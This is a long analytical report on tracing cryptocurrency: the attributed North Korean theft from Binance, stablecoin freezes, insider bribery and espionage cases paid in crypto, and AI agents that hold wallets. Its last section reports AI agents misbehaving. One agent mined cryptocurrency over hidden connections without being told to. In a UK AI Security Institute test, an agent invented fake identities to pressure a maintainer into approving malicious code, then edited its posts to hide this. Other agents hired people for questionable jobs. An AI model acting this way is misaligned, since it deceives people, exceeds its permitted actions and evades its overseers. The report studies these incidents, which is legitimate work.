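Some of the confidence also comes from North Korea's record. White suspected North Korea before analysts had published anything, because it is behind almost every cryptocurrency theft of this size. That is a sensible starting assumption, but the most striking statistics overstate the support for it. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* attributes 85 percent of the value stolen in cryptocurrency hacks in 2026 to North Korea. Most of that value comes from the Binance theft itself, and without it North Korea's share falls to about 44 percent.

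In a 2025 analysis quoted in *North Korean hackers stole over $2 billion in crypto* (2025), Elliptic said that attributing thefts to North Korea "is not an exact science". The firm knew of many other thefts that resembled North Korea's, but it didn't have enough evidence to attribute them.

TRM Labs' figures imply that North Korea had stolen about $5.4 billion by the end of 2025, while Chainalysis put the total at $6.75 billion or more, about 25 percent higher. Such totals can differ partly because firms require different levels of confidence before attributing an attack to North Korea. TRM Labs' 2025 crime report counted only attacks it attributed with at least moderate confidence, and a firm with a lower threshold would get a larger total.

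North Korea denies robbing Binance. Kim Yo Jong, sister of leader Kim Jong Un, called the FBI's announcement "a trite provocation" and accused Washington of blindly blaming her country for international cybercrime (Kim and Kim, 2026, *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack and criticizes FBI probe*). The denial is weak evidence of innocence because North Korea has also denied most earlier attacks linked to it.

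The attribution is probably right, because three firms and the FBI reached the same conclusion, and the FBI can gather evidence that the firms can't. But the firms sell tracing software, often to the same government agencies, and benefit when people believe that the threat is large and that their tools can trace it. Their agreement would also be weaker evidence if they had relied on one another's labels. News coverage adds little independent confirmation, because most of its figures come from these firms.

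The basic facts of the theft are easier to check than the estimate for THORChain. Donnelly links to the main transactions on public websites, and a reader can add up the sums that left Binance's wallets. The THORChain estimate depends on which addresses the firms think the thieves controlled.

### Why the freezes stopped stablecoins

Issuers froze about 45 percent of the money stolen from Binance, while less than 4 percent was frozen after the Bybit theft, mostly because the thieves took different assets. The Bybit thieves stole ether and closely related tokens, while Binance's wallets also held billions of dollars in stablecoins.

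Tether and Circle could use their blocklists without tracing the money far, because much of it was still close to where the thieves first sent it. They needed to learn of the theft quickly and be willing to act.

Tether and Circle did not freeze all of the stablecoins. Donnelly's figures put the two largest USDT transfers out of Binance at about 2.2 billion USDT in total. White estimates that Tether and Circle froze about $2.4 billion, of which Tether's share would be roughly $1.6 billion. The thieves had presumably converted the remaining $600 million or so of USDT before Tether could freeze it. The FBI said it saw them converting stolen assets mainly into ether.

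Bitcoin and ether have no issuer with a blocklist. Thousands of independently run computers apply the same rules and accept any transfer with a valid signature. If one operator refuses to process a thief's transaction, another can. To stop the thief for good, most of the network would have to refuse together or agree to change the rules.

Ethereum's users have reversed a theft once. After a thief drained an investment fund called The DAO in 2016, most of them adopted a change that moved the money to an address from which investors could reclaim it. Others rejected the change and kept the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic. Some people proposed reversing the Bybit theft too, but Ethereum's developers did not. The stolen ether had begun to mix with other people's trades, so reversing the theft could also have reversed unrelated payments.

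Smaller networks can sometimes act faster. Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, has a Security Council that can make emergency changes, and TRM Labs credits it with part of the Binance freeze. Services that run on a blockchain may also be able to pause transfers.

White notes that these freezes don't always get the money back. Tether and Circle can destroy frozen tokens and issue new ones to Binance, so White expects it to recover that money. About $600 million more was frozen by other means, and some of it may be stuck at addresses where neither the thief nor Binance can use it.

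### How much was recovered

Reports of the amount frozen range from nearly $2.7 billion (TRM Labs) to about $3 billion. The most recent figure, from AsiaOne, is $2.85 billion. These figures don't measure how much Binance has recovered.

On November 12, the FBI said it had seized more than $1.2 billion of the stolen cryptocurrency, according to AsiaOne's *FBI says US has seized $1.5b worth of cryptocurrency stolen from Binance* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars. A seizure puts the money under the government's control, and returning it to the owner is a separate step.

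Binance announced the same day that it had replaced all the stolen assets, according to Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist*. This does not mean it had recovered them, as Greig reports that Binance had been using its reserves to replace customers' coins. Ten days later, the exchange had still not confirmed how much it had received back, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026).

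| Result | Bybit, by April 2025 | Binance, by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen | About $1.5 billion | About $6.3 billion |
| Analysts could still see it | 68.57% traceable | No full count; $2.35 billion in addresses linked to the attack |
| Lost from view | 27.59% | No full count; $342 million had entered coinjoins |
| Frozen | 3.84% | About 45% |
| Seized by the US government | No figure | More than $1.2 billion |
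| Returned to the exchange | No full figure | Not disclosed |
| Hackers arrested | None known | None reported |

The gap in arrests is the least surprising. Tracing can identify the group behind a theft without identifying the person who carried it out, and US police can't arrest people in North Korea. A trace may lead to a broker in another country, but Barnhart's account suggests that North Korea may already have been paid by the time police reach the broker. The launderers would then bear the loss from any later freeze.

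The thieves can also succeed while losing most of what they stole. Redbord told Reuters that they "don't have to get a lot off" to make the theft worthwhile. A tenth of the unfrozen money would be about $345 million, nearly as much as the Bitget theft. The $6.3 billion total is around a sixth of North Korea's estimated annual output.

North Korea doesn't need to turn all of its stablecoins into ordinary money. White cites a 2025 report by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of governments that tracks breaches of UN sanctions on North Korea. The team found that North Korea had used stablecoins directly in deals for military equipment and raw materials such as copper. An investigator who waits for the money to reach an exchange could miss such a payment.

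### What carries over to a $5,000 bribe

These thefts differ from a bribe mainly in how an investigation would start. Binance lost billions of dollars and had every reason to report it. Neither party to a bribe would report it, and the employer has no missing money to notice.

Nobody would publish the payer's address either. The FBI could list the Binance thief's addresses because the stolen money led directly to them, but in the invented case, the payer's and worker's addresses would look like millions of others. That case is more like the preparations for the Binance theft than the theft itself. The preparations were small transactions that were public for more than a day before the theft made their purpose clear.

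Even if somebody noticed the bribe, investigators would have to weigh it against other cases. At least three analysis firms and three US agencies worked on the Binance theft, yet estimates of how much was frozen still differ by about $300 million, equal to 60,000 bribes of $5,000. That discrepancy is small for a theft this large, but it shows that success in tracing billions of dollars is little reason to expect anyone to notice a few thousand.

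The worker can also cash out much more easily than the thieves, because selling 5,000 tokens takes a single ordinary trade. The thieves need brokers who can handle hundreds of millions of dollars, and many of the world's exchanges are looking for their money.

The power to freeze stablecoins does extend to bribes. Tether could block 5,000 tokens as easily as 971 million if it received a valid request while the worker still held them. The Binance freeze took about 40 minutes, but it happened during a public emergency. A bribed worker could sell the tokens within an hour of receiving them, long before anyone thought to request a freeze.

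Tracing a large theft could also expose a bribe if the same people were behind both. Suppose North Korean hackers paid the worker from an address that had received some of the Binance money. If an analysis firm had already linked that address to the theft, screening software at the worker's exchange might raise an alert, even though nobody was looking for a bribe.

Once police have a starting address, the bribe in the invented case is far easier to trace than either theft, because the tokens reach the worker's exchange in only two transfers. An analyst could follow both transfers in minutes.

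## Insiders who were paid in cryptocurrency and how they were found

Some real insiders took payments close to the $5,000 in the invented case, while others took far more. Court papers and news reports usually give the sum and what the insider did for it. They give less detail about what first raised suspicion, which would be the best evidence of whether such payments come to light on their own.

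### Peter Williams and the Russian broker

Peter Williams, an Australian, worked for Trenchant, which makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies. These tools include zero-day exploits, which take advantage of flaws that the software's maker hasn't yet fixed. In April 2022, Williams created an email account in the name of "John Taylor" and offered one of the company's exploits to Operation Zero, a Russian firm that buys and resells them.

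The first contract was worth about $240,000 in cryptocurrency, according to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*. Operation Zero generally agreed to pay part of the price once it had confirmed the code worked, and more if the code kept working. One contract offered $10,000 a month for at least three months of support. Another, from December 2023, promised $2 million, in line with a reward the firm had advertised that September.

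Williams sold at least eight components. The contracts promised up to $4 million, and he received $1.3 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Zero Day notes that he may have received more, because the court documents describe only upfront payments "in excess of" that sum.

Williams moved the money through several cryptocurrency accounts and then through a swap service that required no account and generally asked for identification only when it flagged a transaction. He then converted it to ordinary money and deposited it in bank accounts he controlled in the United States and Australia. The swap service made it harder to connect the deposits with Operation Zero, but the banks had records of them. His spending included more than $715,000 on luxury holidays and a down payment on a house in Washington.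 There is no public evidence that a bank or exchange reported the transactions as suspicious.

The first known lead came in October 2024, two and a half years after Williams contacted Operation Zero, when Trenchant learned that a foreign broker had some of its stolen software. According to Zero Day, the FBI probably told the company. Trenchant confirmed that the broker was selling one of the company's components and opened an internal investigation. It assigned Williams, who had become general manager that month, to supervise the investigator.

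The internal investigation found no breach of the secure network, except that a former employee had improperly connected an isolated device to the internet. In February 2025, Williams told another employee that the company suspected him of secretly working for someone else. The company later fired that man, who says he stole nothing.

Williams kept selling while the FBI carried out its own investigation. In June 2025, he signed a $500,000 contract, sent the code and met FBI agents a few days later. In another interview in July, he told them that the thief had most likely copied the code to an external drive, which was how he had done it himself. In August, he moved the contract's first payment, $300,000, to one of his bank accounts. The agents confronted him with their evidence that month, and he confessed. In February 2026, a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison.

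The public documents don't explain how the agents narrowed their search to Williams. They may well have used bank or exchange records, but by then they knew that someone had sold the code. Operation Zero had resold some of the tools to at least one unauthorised user, so any tracing came too late to prevent the harm.

The resale probably helped expose him. Williams himself noticed that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians. Stolen software can turn up elsewhere and lead investigators back to the company that made it. Bribing a worker to ignore an alarm or open a door may leave no comparable evidence.

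### Payments the FBI made or monitored

In April 2020, Jonathan Toebbe mailed a package to a foreign government. It contained a sample of secret information about US nuclear submarines and instructions for buying more, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Maryland Nuclear Engineer and Spouse Arrested on Espionage-Related Charges*. An undercover FBI agent later corresponded with him, posing as the government's representative.

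The agent sent Toebbe $10,000 in June 2021 as a sign of good faith. Later that month, Toebbe left a memory card inside half a peanut butter sandwich at an agreed spot in West Virginia, while his wife, Diana, kept watch. The agent collected it and paid another $20,000. The agent later paid $70,000 for a second card, hidden in a chewing gum package. The FBI arrested the couple in October when he delivered another card.

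Toebbe took the $100,000 in Monero, but its privacy did not protect him from the FBI, which made the payments and so knew the time and amount of each. Agents did not need to trace the money to identify him because he had to deliver the cards in person.

Guochun He and Zheng Wang, whom US prosecutors describe as Chinese intelligence officers, believed they had recruited a US government employee to report on the criminal case against the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. *Two suspected Chinese intelligence officers allegedly tried to interfere* (Tucker and Merchant, 2022) reported that the employee was a double agent and that the FBI oversaw his contacts with them. Guochun He allegedly paid the employee about $61,000 in bitcoin, including $41,000 for a page of apparently secret plans that the US government had made up for the purpose.

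According to Blockworks' *Chinese Officials Hoped CoinJoin Would Hide Bitcoin Bribes*, He had told the employee that bitcoin was "private and safe". After prosecutors made the charges public in October 2022, Elliptic used details in the complaint to find the transactions and traced all the payments back to the coinjoin program Wasabi.

This trace identified the software but not the men, whom the FBI already knew about through the double agent. Elliptic also knew from the complaint which payments to look for, an advantage that nobody searching for an unknown bribe would have.

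### Bribes from criminals

In the Coinbase case, criminals bribed customer support workers outside the United States to hand over customer records. The scheme had been running for months before Coinbase's security staff noticed suspicious activity in January 2025 (Cluley, 2026, *Coinbase insider who sold customer data to criminals arrested in India*). In May, the criminals demanded $20 million and threatened to publish the details of nearly 70,000 customers. Coinbase refused to pay. It estimated that the breach could cost up to $400 million (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack*).

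Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, has said that gangs offered support workers bribes of $250,000. Neither account describes how the gangs paid workers who accepted, so the bribes may not have been in cryptocurrency. The suspicious activity was probably in how workers used Coinbase's own systems, which the company could see.

Marat Tambiev, an investigator in Moscow, allegedly took a much larger bribe from hackers he had arrested. One of them, Konstantin Bergman, testified that in January 2022 Tambiev offered to let the group keep half of its bitcoin in return for the rest. They spent the night at his office going through their wallets and counted 5,212.9 bitcoin, according to Cryptonewz's *He Got Arrested in Russia for a Bitcoin Bribe* (2023). By morning they had paid him 2,718.66 bitcoin, slightly more than half.

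Russian authorities arrested Tambiev that March. On his laptop, they found a file called "Retirement" with photographs of handwritten seed phrases, lists of words that can restore a wallet's keys. The phrases were for two wallets that held about 1,032 bitcoin. The article gives no reason for his colleagues' suspicions. As of July 2023, no court had ruled on his guilt.

The public tracing came later, when the analysis firm Crystal identified the wallets from partly redacted addresses in leaked court papers. Crystal also found related payments of 1,032 and 654 bitcoin. Together with the money in the seized wallets, these add up to 2,718 bitcoin, the amount in the hackers' testimony. The match is useful corroboration, but the figure was already public, so Crystal may have known what total to look for. Crystal thought the additional payments had probably gone to other officials, but this can't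 be established from the sums alone.

Most of the 654 bitcoin went to exchanges during 2022. One was WhiteBit, whose chief executive said the transactions had a low risk score and did not look suspicious. They had arrived through a broker, which may have obscured the source.

### Soldiers paid by foreign states

The sums in Taiwan's recent espionage cases are much closer to the invented bribe. One army captain, surnamed You, allegedly received NT$150,000 (about $4,800) in the stablecoin USDT. After he mentioned online that he was looking for a loan, a Chinese contact offered him money for military documents, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Prosecutors allege that he sold the information in 2022 and 2023. Investigators searched his home and seized his phone and chat records on January 9, more than a year after he had left the army, according to Taiwan News.

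Taiwan News reported in September 2024 that prosecutors had charged a military police lieutenant surnamed Han, who wanted to pay off a loan, with selling seven secret documents for more than 8,000 USDT (about $8,100). They say he converted the tokens into local currency. In another case, a former sergeant in debt persuaded a serving officer to supply training materials, for which China allegedly paid around $2,500 in cryptocurrency. The officer had refused at first, according to TaiwanPlus' *Two Military Personnel Charged With Spying in Return for Crypto*.

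A Taiwanese television presenter surnamed Lin allegedly passed bribes to several soldiers. The Ciaotou District Prosecutors Office (2026) accuses him of moving the money from 2023 onward through his own bank accounts and his accounts at the exchanges Binance and OKX. Prosecutors say he distributed funds to 11 people and received 4,325 USDT for making political videos in 2025. They charged six military personnel along with him. In their announcement, they do not say whether a report from an exchange started the investigation.

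Taiwan has also convicted people in such cases. DL News' *Eight jailed after China used crypto to pay its spies in Taiwan* reports that eight current and former officers received sentences of 18 months to 13 years.

Soldiers can also be bribed without cryptocurrency. In an April 2026 case, the Ciaotou District Prosecutors Office (2026) alleges that a foreign group bribed nine current and former members of Taiwan's forces through a bank account it had borrowed from a local man.

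Tips from fellow soldiers can be a better source of leads than payments. In a 2024 case in which four people confessed, officers and soldiers tipped off the defence ministry, and investigators then began reviewing the suspects and tracing their finances (Taipei Times, 2024). It is unclear whether the suspects received cryptocurrency.

Su Tzu-yun, a researcher at a state-run defence institute, thinks Taiwan should make more use of its rewards for reporting spies. The reward for one suspected spy is NT$5 million, about 33 times what You allegedly received. Su also says that Chinese intelligence services use illegal moneylenders to find people desperate for cash. If so, an employer who knows about a soldier's debts may notice the risk before any cryptocurrency exchange does.

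People who refuse bribes can also become witnesses. Financial News describes a South Korean case in which an officer turned down money for military information. Armstrong roughly guessed that if criminals offered $250,000 to 1,000 people, one or two would accept. If each of the other 998 had only a 1 percent chance of reporting the offer, and they decided independently, the company would almost certainly hear about it. There are no such witnesses if the payer approaches only one person and that person accepts.

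Israel has arrested many people whom Iran allegedly recruited on Telegram and paid in cryptocurrency. New Lines Magazine's *Dozens of Israelis Were Recruited via Telegram to Spy for Iran* (2026), citing the newspaper Haaretz, reports at least 70 arrests over a few months. It says none of the suspects had access to classified information, so most were not insiders in the usual sense. Or Beilin, a civilian charged in 2025, allegedly received about $9,000, according to JNS's *IDF soldier charged over contact with Iranians*.

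Raz Cohen, an army reservist with sensitive access, allegedly sent Iran 27 pictures and videos showing how Israel's Iron Dome air defence system worked, for about $1,000 in cryptocurrency (All Israel News). His contact with Iran lasted about a month and ended in February 2026, and prosecutors charged him on March 20, according to *How $1,000 in Crypto Bought Israel’s Missile Defense Secrets* (Okoth, 2026).

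Another reservist, Maor Kringel, allegedly worked for Iran for more than a year before police arrested him in August 2025. The tasks he was given included killing his commanding officer, according to Iran International's *Israeli army reservist indicted on Iran spying charges* (2025). In both cases, it is unclear whether investigators first noticed the payments, the messages or something else.

In South Korea, a cryptocurrency exchange employee recruited an army captain for North Korean hackers. The captain received bitcoin worth $33,500 and the recruiter received $487,000, according to Bitcoin Magazine. Earlier reports gave higher figures. The hackers had been in contact with the captain since 2020, and in January 2022 they told the recruiter to buy a device for breaking into the military's command network, according to Forkast's *South Korean crypto CEO admits to selling military secrets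 to North Korea*. The attempt failed, but the captain had already leaked other secrets.

Police announced the arrests in April 2022 (DW's *S. Korea arrests businessman, army captain on spying charges* (2022)). According to DL News' *Crypto exchange staffer jailed for selling military secrets to North Korea*, investigators traced the recruiter's bitcoin to North Korean wallets, and military police stopped the attack. The payments could have exposed the plot if analysts had already flagged those wallets, but investigators may have traced the bitcoin only after the arrests, as evidence against people they had already found. The available accounts don't make clear which happened.

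### Thefts from known wallets

Tracing played a part earlier in the investigation of a theft from the US Marshals Service, which looks after much of the cryptocurrency seized by the US government. Someone took about $24.9 million from government wallets in 2024. According to *U.S. Marshals Service under scrutiny after insider allegedly stole $25 million* (Roberts, 2026), the independent investigator ZachXBT publicly linked the money in January 2026 to John Daghita, reportedly the son of the head of a company that helped the Marshals sell seized assets.

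Daghita had allegedly given himself away during an argument with another criminal on Telegram. To prove how rich he was, he moved large sums between wallets while someone recorded the conversation. ZachXBT traced $23 million through the wallets back to assets that the government had seized after the 2016 hack of the exchange Bitfinex, according to ImmuniWeb's *A US Federal Contractor Linked To The $46M Crypto Theft Arrested* (2026). French police arrested Daghita on the Caribbean island of Saint Martin in March, in a joint operation with the FBI. By then, the amount allegedly stolen had grown to more than $46 million, according to a statement by the FBI's director in Gizmodo's *FBI Arrests Man Who Allegedly Stole $46 Million Worth of Crypto*.

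Even this case began with evidence from outside the ledger, because the recording supplied the suspect and the starting addresses. The ledger then showed that the money had belonged to the government, which the recording could not show. ZachXBT could recognise this because the victim's addresses were known.

If Daghita had instead received $23 million in bribes from an unknown payer, the same recording would have shown that he was rich, but the trace would have ended at an address no one recognized.

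Known addresses are of little use if nobody checks whether transfers from them are legitimate. Patrick Yaroch, a senior FBI agent, used his access to the bureau's systems to take more than $2.4 million in cryptocurrency from the wallets of foreign hackers and crime victims. He made 100 transfers from 79 wallets connected to 35 FBI investigations, starting in December 2024, according to Greig (2026), in *FBI agent pleads guilty to stealing $2.4 million in crypto*. The case came to light after he confessed to a Justice Department employee in July 2026, about 19 months after the first transfer.

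The FBI had been monitoring the accounts, according to *FBI agent accused of stealing nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency*, a CNN report published by KGUN 9. An analyst who saw money leave a hacker's wallet might reasonably have assumed that the hacker had moved it. The first public estimate of the theft was a little over $900,000, less than half the amount in the guilty plea.

In March 2015, US authorities charged two members of a task force on the drug market Silk Road with stealing bitcoin during the investigation (U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Federal Agents Charged With Bitcoin Money Laundering and Wire Fraud*). One was Shaun Bridges, a Secret Service agent. The following month, the Justice Department learned that Bridges might still have the key to a government wallet containing $700,000 in bitcoin and urged the Secret Service to move it.

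The Secret Service had a warning about whom to suspect but did nothing, and someone took the bitcoin it had seized. It found out only when a court ordered it to pay back part of the seized funds, according to Fortune's *Secret Service Agent Suspected in Additional Bitcoin Thefts* (2016), though anyone could have seen the wallet's balance fall on the public ledger.

### What first raised suspicion

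The table covers 13 cases of insiders who took bribes or sold secrets, followed by the three thefts. "Unclear" means that the available public accounts don't show what the first lead was or when tracing took place.

| Case | Sum and currency | Known duration | First known lead | When tracing came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Williams | More than $1.3 million, currency not named | April 2022 to August 2025 | Stolen code in a foreign broker's hands | Unclear, but after the first lead |
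| Jonathan Toebbe | $100,000 in Monero | April 2020 to October 2021 | His package to a foreign government | Not needed |
| He and Wang's supposed recruit | About $61,000 in bitcoin | First payment October 2021, charges October 2022 | The recruit worked with the FBI | Elliptic traced it after the charges |
| Coinbase support workers | Not known, possibly not cryptocurrency | Months before January 2025 | Activity noticed by security staff | Unclear |
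| Marat Tambiev | 1,032 bitcoin seized, 2,718 alleged | January to March 2022 | Unclear | Crystal traced it after the arrest |
| South Korean captain | $33,500 in bitcoin | 2020 to 2022 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Captain You, Taiwan | NT$150,000 in USDT | 2022 to 2023 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Lieutenant Han, Taiwan | More than 8,000 USDT | From 2022 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Lin and six military personnel, Taiwan | Total bribes not given | From 2023 | Unclear | Unclear |
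| Former sergeant and officer, Taiwan | About $2,500 in cryptocurrency | Not given | Unclear | Unclear |
| Eight officers, Taiwan | Cryptocurrency, sum not given | Not given | Unclear | Unclear |
| Raz Cohen, Israel | About $1,000 in cryptocurrency | About a month | Unclear | Unclear |
| Maor Kringel, Israel | Cryptocurrency, sum not given | Mid-2024 to August 2025 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Theft: John Daghita | More than $46 million alleged | 2024 to January 2026 | Recorded argument, then a trace to government wallets | Before the arrest |
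| Theft: Patrick Yaroch | More than $2.4 million | December 2024 to July 2026 | His confession | Unclear |
| Theft: Shaun Bridges | About $700,000 in bitcoin | 2015 | Warning that he might have the key | Unclear |

None of the 13 payment cases is known to have started with a lead from the blockchain. In four of them, the first lead is public and came from another source. In the other nine, the first lead is unclear.

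Four cases are too few to establish that the ledger rarely provides the first lead. Even if it did so in a quarter of cases that come to light, a sample of four would have a 32 percent chance of including none. The FBI controlled Toebbe's payments and monitored the bribes from He, so nobody had a chance to discover those payments independently. The Coinbase workers may have received ordinary money. Williams's is therefore the only case in the table where an insider definitely took cryptocurrency from a real buyer and the first lead is public.

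The four cases also differ in whether anyone discovered the scheme before it did harm. The FBI learned of Toebbe's plan before he sold anything, and the person He and Wang believed they had recruited gave them a fake document. Trenchant and Coinbase discovered what their insiders were doing only after the buyers had the secrets.

### Undetected bribes and undisclosed leads

The table can include only bribes that somebody discovered, so it can't show what share went undetected. Thirteen discovered bribes could be most of a total of 20 or less than 1 percent of a total of 2,000. At best, the table can show which kinds of leads are common among discovered cases.

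Undiscovered cases probably differ from these too. Many people in the table stayed in contact with the buyer for months or years, which gave investigators more messages, payments and deliveries to find. Undercover operations are also likely to be overrepresented, because the FBI could record everything as it happened and present it in court. A single payment for a single act would leave less evidence, so the table probably makes bribery look easier to detect than it is.

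Secrecy could bias the count the other way. An exchange's suspicious activity report is confidential in the United States, so a case that began with one might appear in court to have begun with an interview or a search. Police and intelligence agencies may also hide a lead to protect an informant or keep a method secret. In the Williams case, the public record does not show how the FBI or anyone else learned that the foreign broker had the code.

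A payment could be the real first lead in an Israeli case without the public learning of it. In July 2026, Israel's defence minister imposed sanctions on 37 wallets belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which officials had found with the help of the intelligence community (NBCTF's *Defense Minister Israel Katz imposed sanctions on dozens of cryptocurrency wallets* (2026)). Those wallets were meant to fund Hezbollah and other armed groups, and there is no public evidence that they paid Israeli recruits. But if the security services found a wallet that did, they could look up everyone it had paid. They would have good reason to leave this out of an indictment, since Iran could change its wallets in response.

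Because nine cases are unclear, the ledger may have provided the first lead in anywhere from zero to nine of the 13 cases, or up to 69 percent. Police and exchanges could narrow that range by publishing how many bribery investigations began with a report about a payment. They could do this without identifying the suspects or describing how they found them.

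## AI agents that hold wallets and pay people

People decided on the payments in all of those bribery cases, as far as the public accounts show. An AI agent could now make such a payment. An agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a wallet, that works through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. The ledger entries would look the same if an agent had paid the worker in the invented case.

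### Who holds the keys

In the simplest arrangement, the operator (the person or company running the agent) gives the agent's software a private key, and the agent can then make transactions on the ledger without going through an intermediary company. Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues (2025) write in *SoK: Security and Privacy of AI Agents for Blockchain* that agents often need their users' private keys to work, which makes them a target for attackers. Open-source toolkits such as Coinbase's AgentKit let an agent manage a wallet, and Marino and Juels think an agent might also write such tools for itself.

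Alternatively, a provider holds the keys and signs only transfers that fit the customer's rules. A program on the blockchain can enforce similar rules. *SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes wallets that check every operation before executing it, for example against a cap on total spending. A simpler method is an allowance, which lets the agent's address spend up to a fixed number of tokens from the owner's balance. When the owner grants an allowance on the ledger, the entry includes both addresses, so an investigator who has found the agent's address could trace it to the owner's.

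The third option is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that can hide a program's data even from the machine's owner. The hardware can also certify which code it ran. ElizaOS, a toolkit for building agents, has a partnership with the blockchain network Oasis that lets developers run agents this way on many machines. The protection depends on the hardware, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that users must trust the manufacturer not to have kept a copy of the key.

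| Where the keys are | Who can see what the agent is doing | Who can limit its payments | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the agent's software | Operator, if it keeps logs | Operator, through instructions that the agent may not follow | Operator, by shutting the agent down or moving the funds |
| With a provider | Operator and provider | Provider, under the customer's rules | Operator or provider |
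| In sealed hardware | Perhaps nobody, beyond what the program reveals | Whoever wrote the program, before it started | Whoever runs the machines, if all of them cooperate |

The public ledger and a stablecoin issuer's power to freeze tokens work the same way in all three arrangements.

### What x402 records

Several companies have written standards for payments by agents. The best known, x402, takes its name from "402 Payment Required", a response code that the web's designers included long ago but hardly anyone used. A purchase works like this:

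1. The agent asks a website for a page, some data or a service.
2. The website replies with a price, a currency and an address to pay.
3. The agent signs a transfer and repeats its request with the payment or proof of payment attached.
4. The website checks the payment and delivers what the agent asked for.

A third party, called a facilitator, may submit the transfer to the blockchain and cover the network fee. The ledger shows the same details as for any other transfer. The website may have recorded what the agent bought, and the operator may have recorded why. Zhang and colleagues also describe systems in which agents exchange signed updates privately and settle the total later in one transaction, so the individual payments never reach the ledger.

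Most of these payments are in stablecoins, according to Allen and colleagues, and they are usually tiny. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) cites launch figures from Agent.market, a marketplace for agents, of 69,000 bots, 165 million transactions and $50 million in total volume. The average transaction was about 30 cents, so a $5,000 payment would be more than 16,000 times as large and easy to spot among them. But x402 is designed for buying things from websites, so an agent paying a worker's wallet would probably make an ordinary transfer, with no request or price attached for an investigator to find.

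### Mistakes, mining and fake identities

Marino and Juels recount three incidents involving agents and cryptocurrency. An agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker tricked another agent, AIxbt, into sending about $100,000 in ether. At Alibaba, researchers discovered that an agent they were developing had, without being told to, opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency (earn new coins by doing computing work for a blockchain).

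A spending cap of $1,000 would have prevented the first two losses. It would do less to stop a bribe, because an agent with a generous budget for contractors could pay a worker $5,000 without breaking any rule. Zhang and colleagues call this general problem "misuse under valid authorization". The Alibaba case is more worrying because an agent that finds its own source of money may not be spending from a budget at all.

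The clearest case of agents targeting real people did not involve money. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with agents using seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

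In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

Like a bribed worker, that maintainer had access that the agent needed. The agent tried to deceive the maintainer rather than pay them, but it chose the target and the approach itself.

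AISI had made this easier by deliberately allowing internet access and switching off the developers' safety filters for cyberattacks. Some prompts also wrongly led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the permitted limits. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, took the incident more seriously because similar behaviour has appeared in models from several developers. Mitchell is right that people created the conditions, but the faulty prompts cannot be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agents exceeded the limits even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

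AISI's investigation is encouraging. Its security team noticed unusual traffic leaving through Tor, stopped every run within an hour, and then read the agents' transcripts. Few human bribers leave such a step-by-step record of what they did. An investigator who can identify an agent's operator may find much better evidence in the agent's logs than on any ledger, if the operator kept them.

None of these incidents was a bribe by an AI acting on its own. Marino and Juels mention bribery only as something agents could do. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers agents that hire people to commit crimes, but its main cases are scenarios. The lack of a confirmed example is weak evidence that no AI has paid a bribe on its own, because a payment from an agent looks like any other.

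### Hiring people through RentAHuman

AI agents can already hire people for lawful work and for some work that looks legally questionable. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, invites AI agents to post jobs for humans. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 job posts that were publicly visible on February 20.

Of these posts, 99 (32.7 percent) came through channels meant for software rather than the ordinary website. This does not show that an AI acted alone in any of them, because a person can use a software channel or may be approving what an agent posts. The share of automated posts could also be higher, because a program can operate the ordinary website.

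The median pay was $25 per worker. One post asked someone to bring an item to a named person in Barcelona at an exact time. The item was a cold Pepsi in Krook's copy of what appears to be the same advertisement. Other posts were less innocent. A software account offered money for phone calls to a public library, and the answers went straight back to a program. Another, posted through the ordinary website, sought an engineer to impersonate someone in job interviews for $60 an hour.

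Workers had no reliable way to tell whether an AI was hiring them. The site's data labelled the poster as "human" in 300 of the 303 posts, including all 99 from the software channels. An investigator could learn more from each poster's account number, which shows the channel used. The site also holds payments until the work is done, so it should have records of both parties. Only 13 posts set their price in cryptocurrency.

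The study shows what people and agents ask for more reliably than what they pay for, because its counts of filled jobs conflict. One of the researchers applied for a small job, did the work and was never paid.

These jobs also differ from bribes in what the worker knows. Krook discusses workers who unknowingly carry out part of a crime and so may not be guilty of it. A worker who takes $5,000 to misuse their access usually knows they are betraying their employer, even if they don't know the payer is a machine. Prosecutors could charge the worker as in any other bribery case. Deciding who else to charge is harder. Krook proposes holding users responsible for their agents' well-known risks, even if the users had no criminal intent.

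### Identity checks since RepliBench

In 2025, identity checks seemed a serious obstacle for an agent acting alone. AISI's *RepliBench* tested seven models on skills they would need to copy themselves across the internet, including getting money. The models handled cryptocurrency transactions well. But they failed completely when they had to produce a selfie and a matching fake identity document to fool a simple check, and some drew the document from basic shapes.

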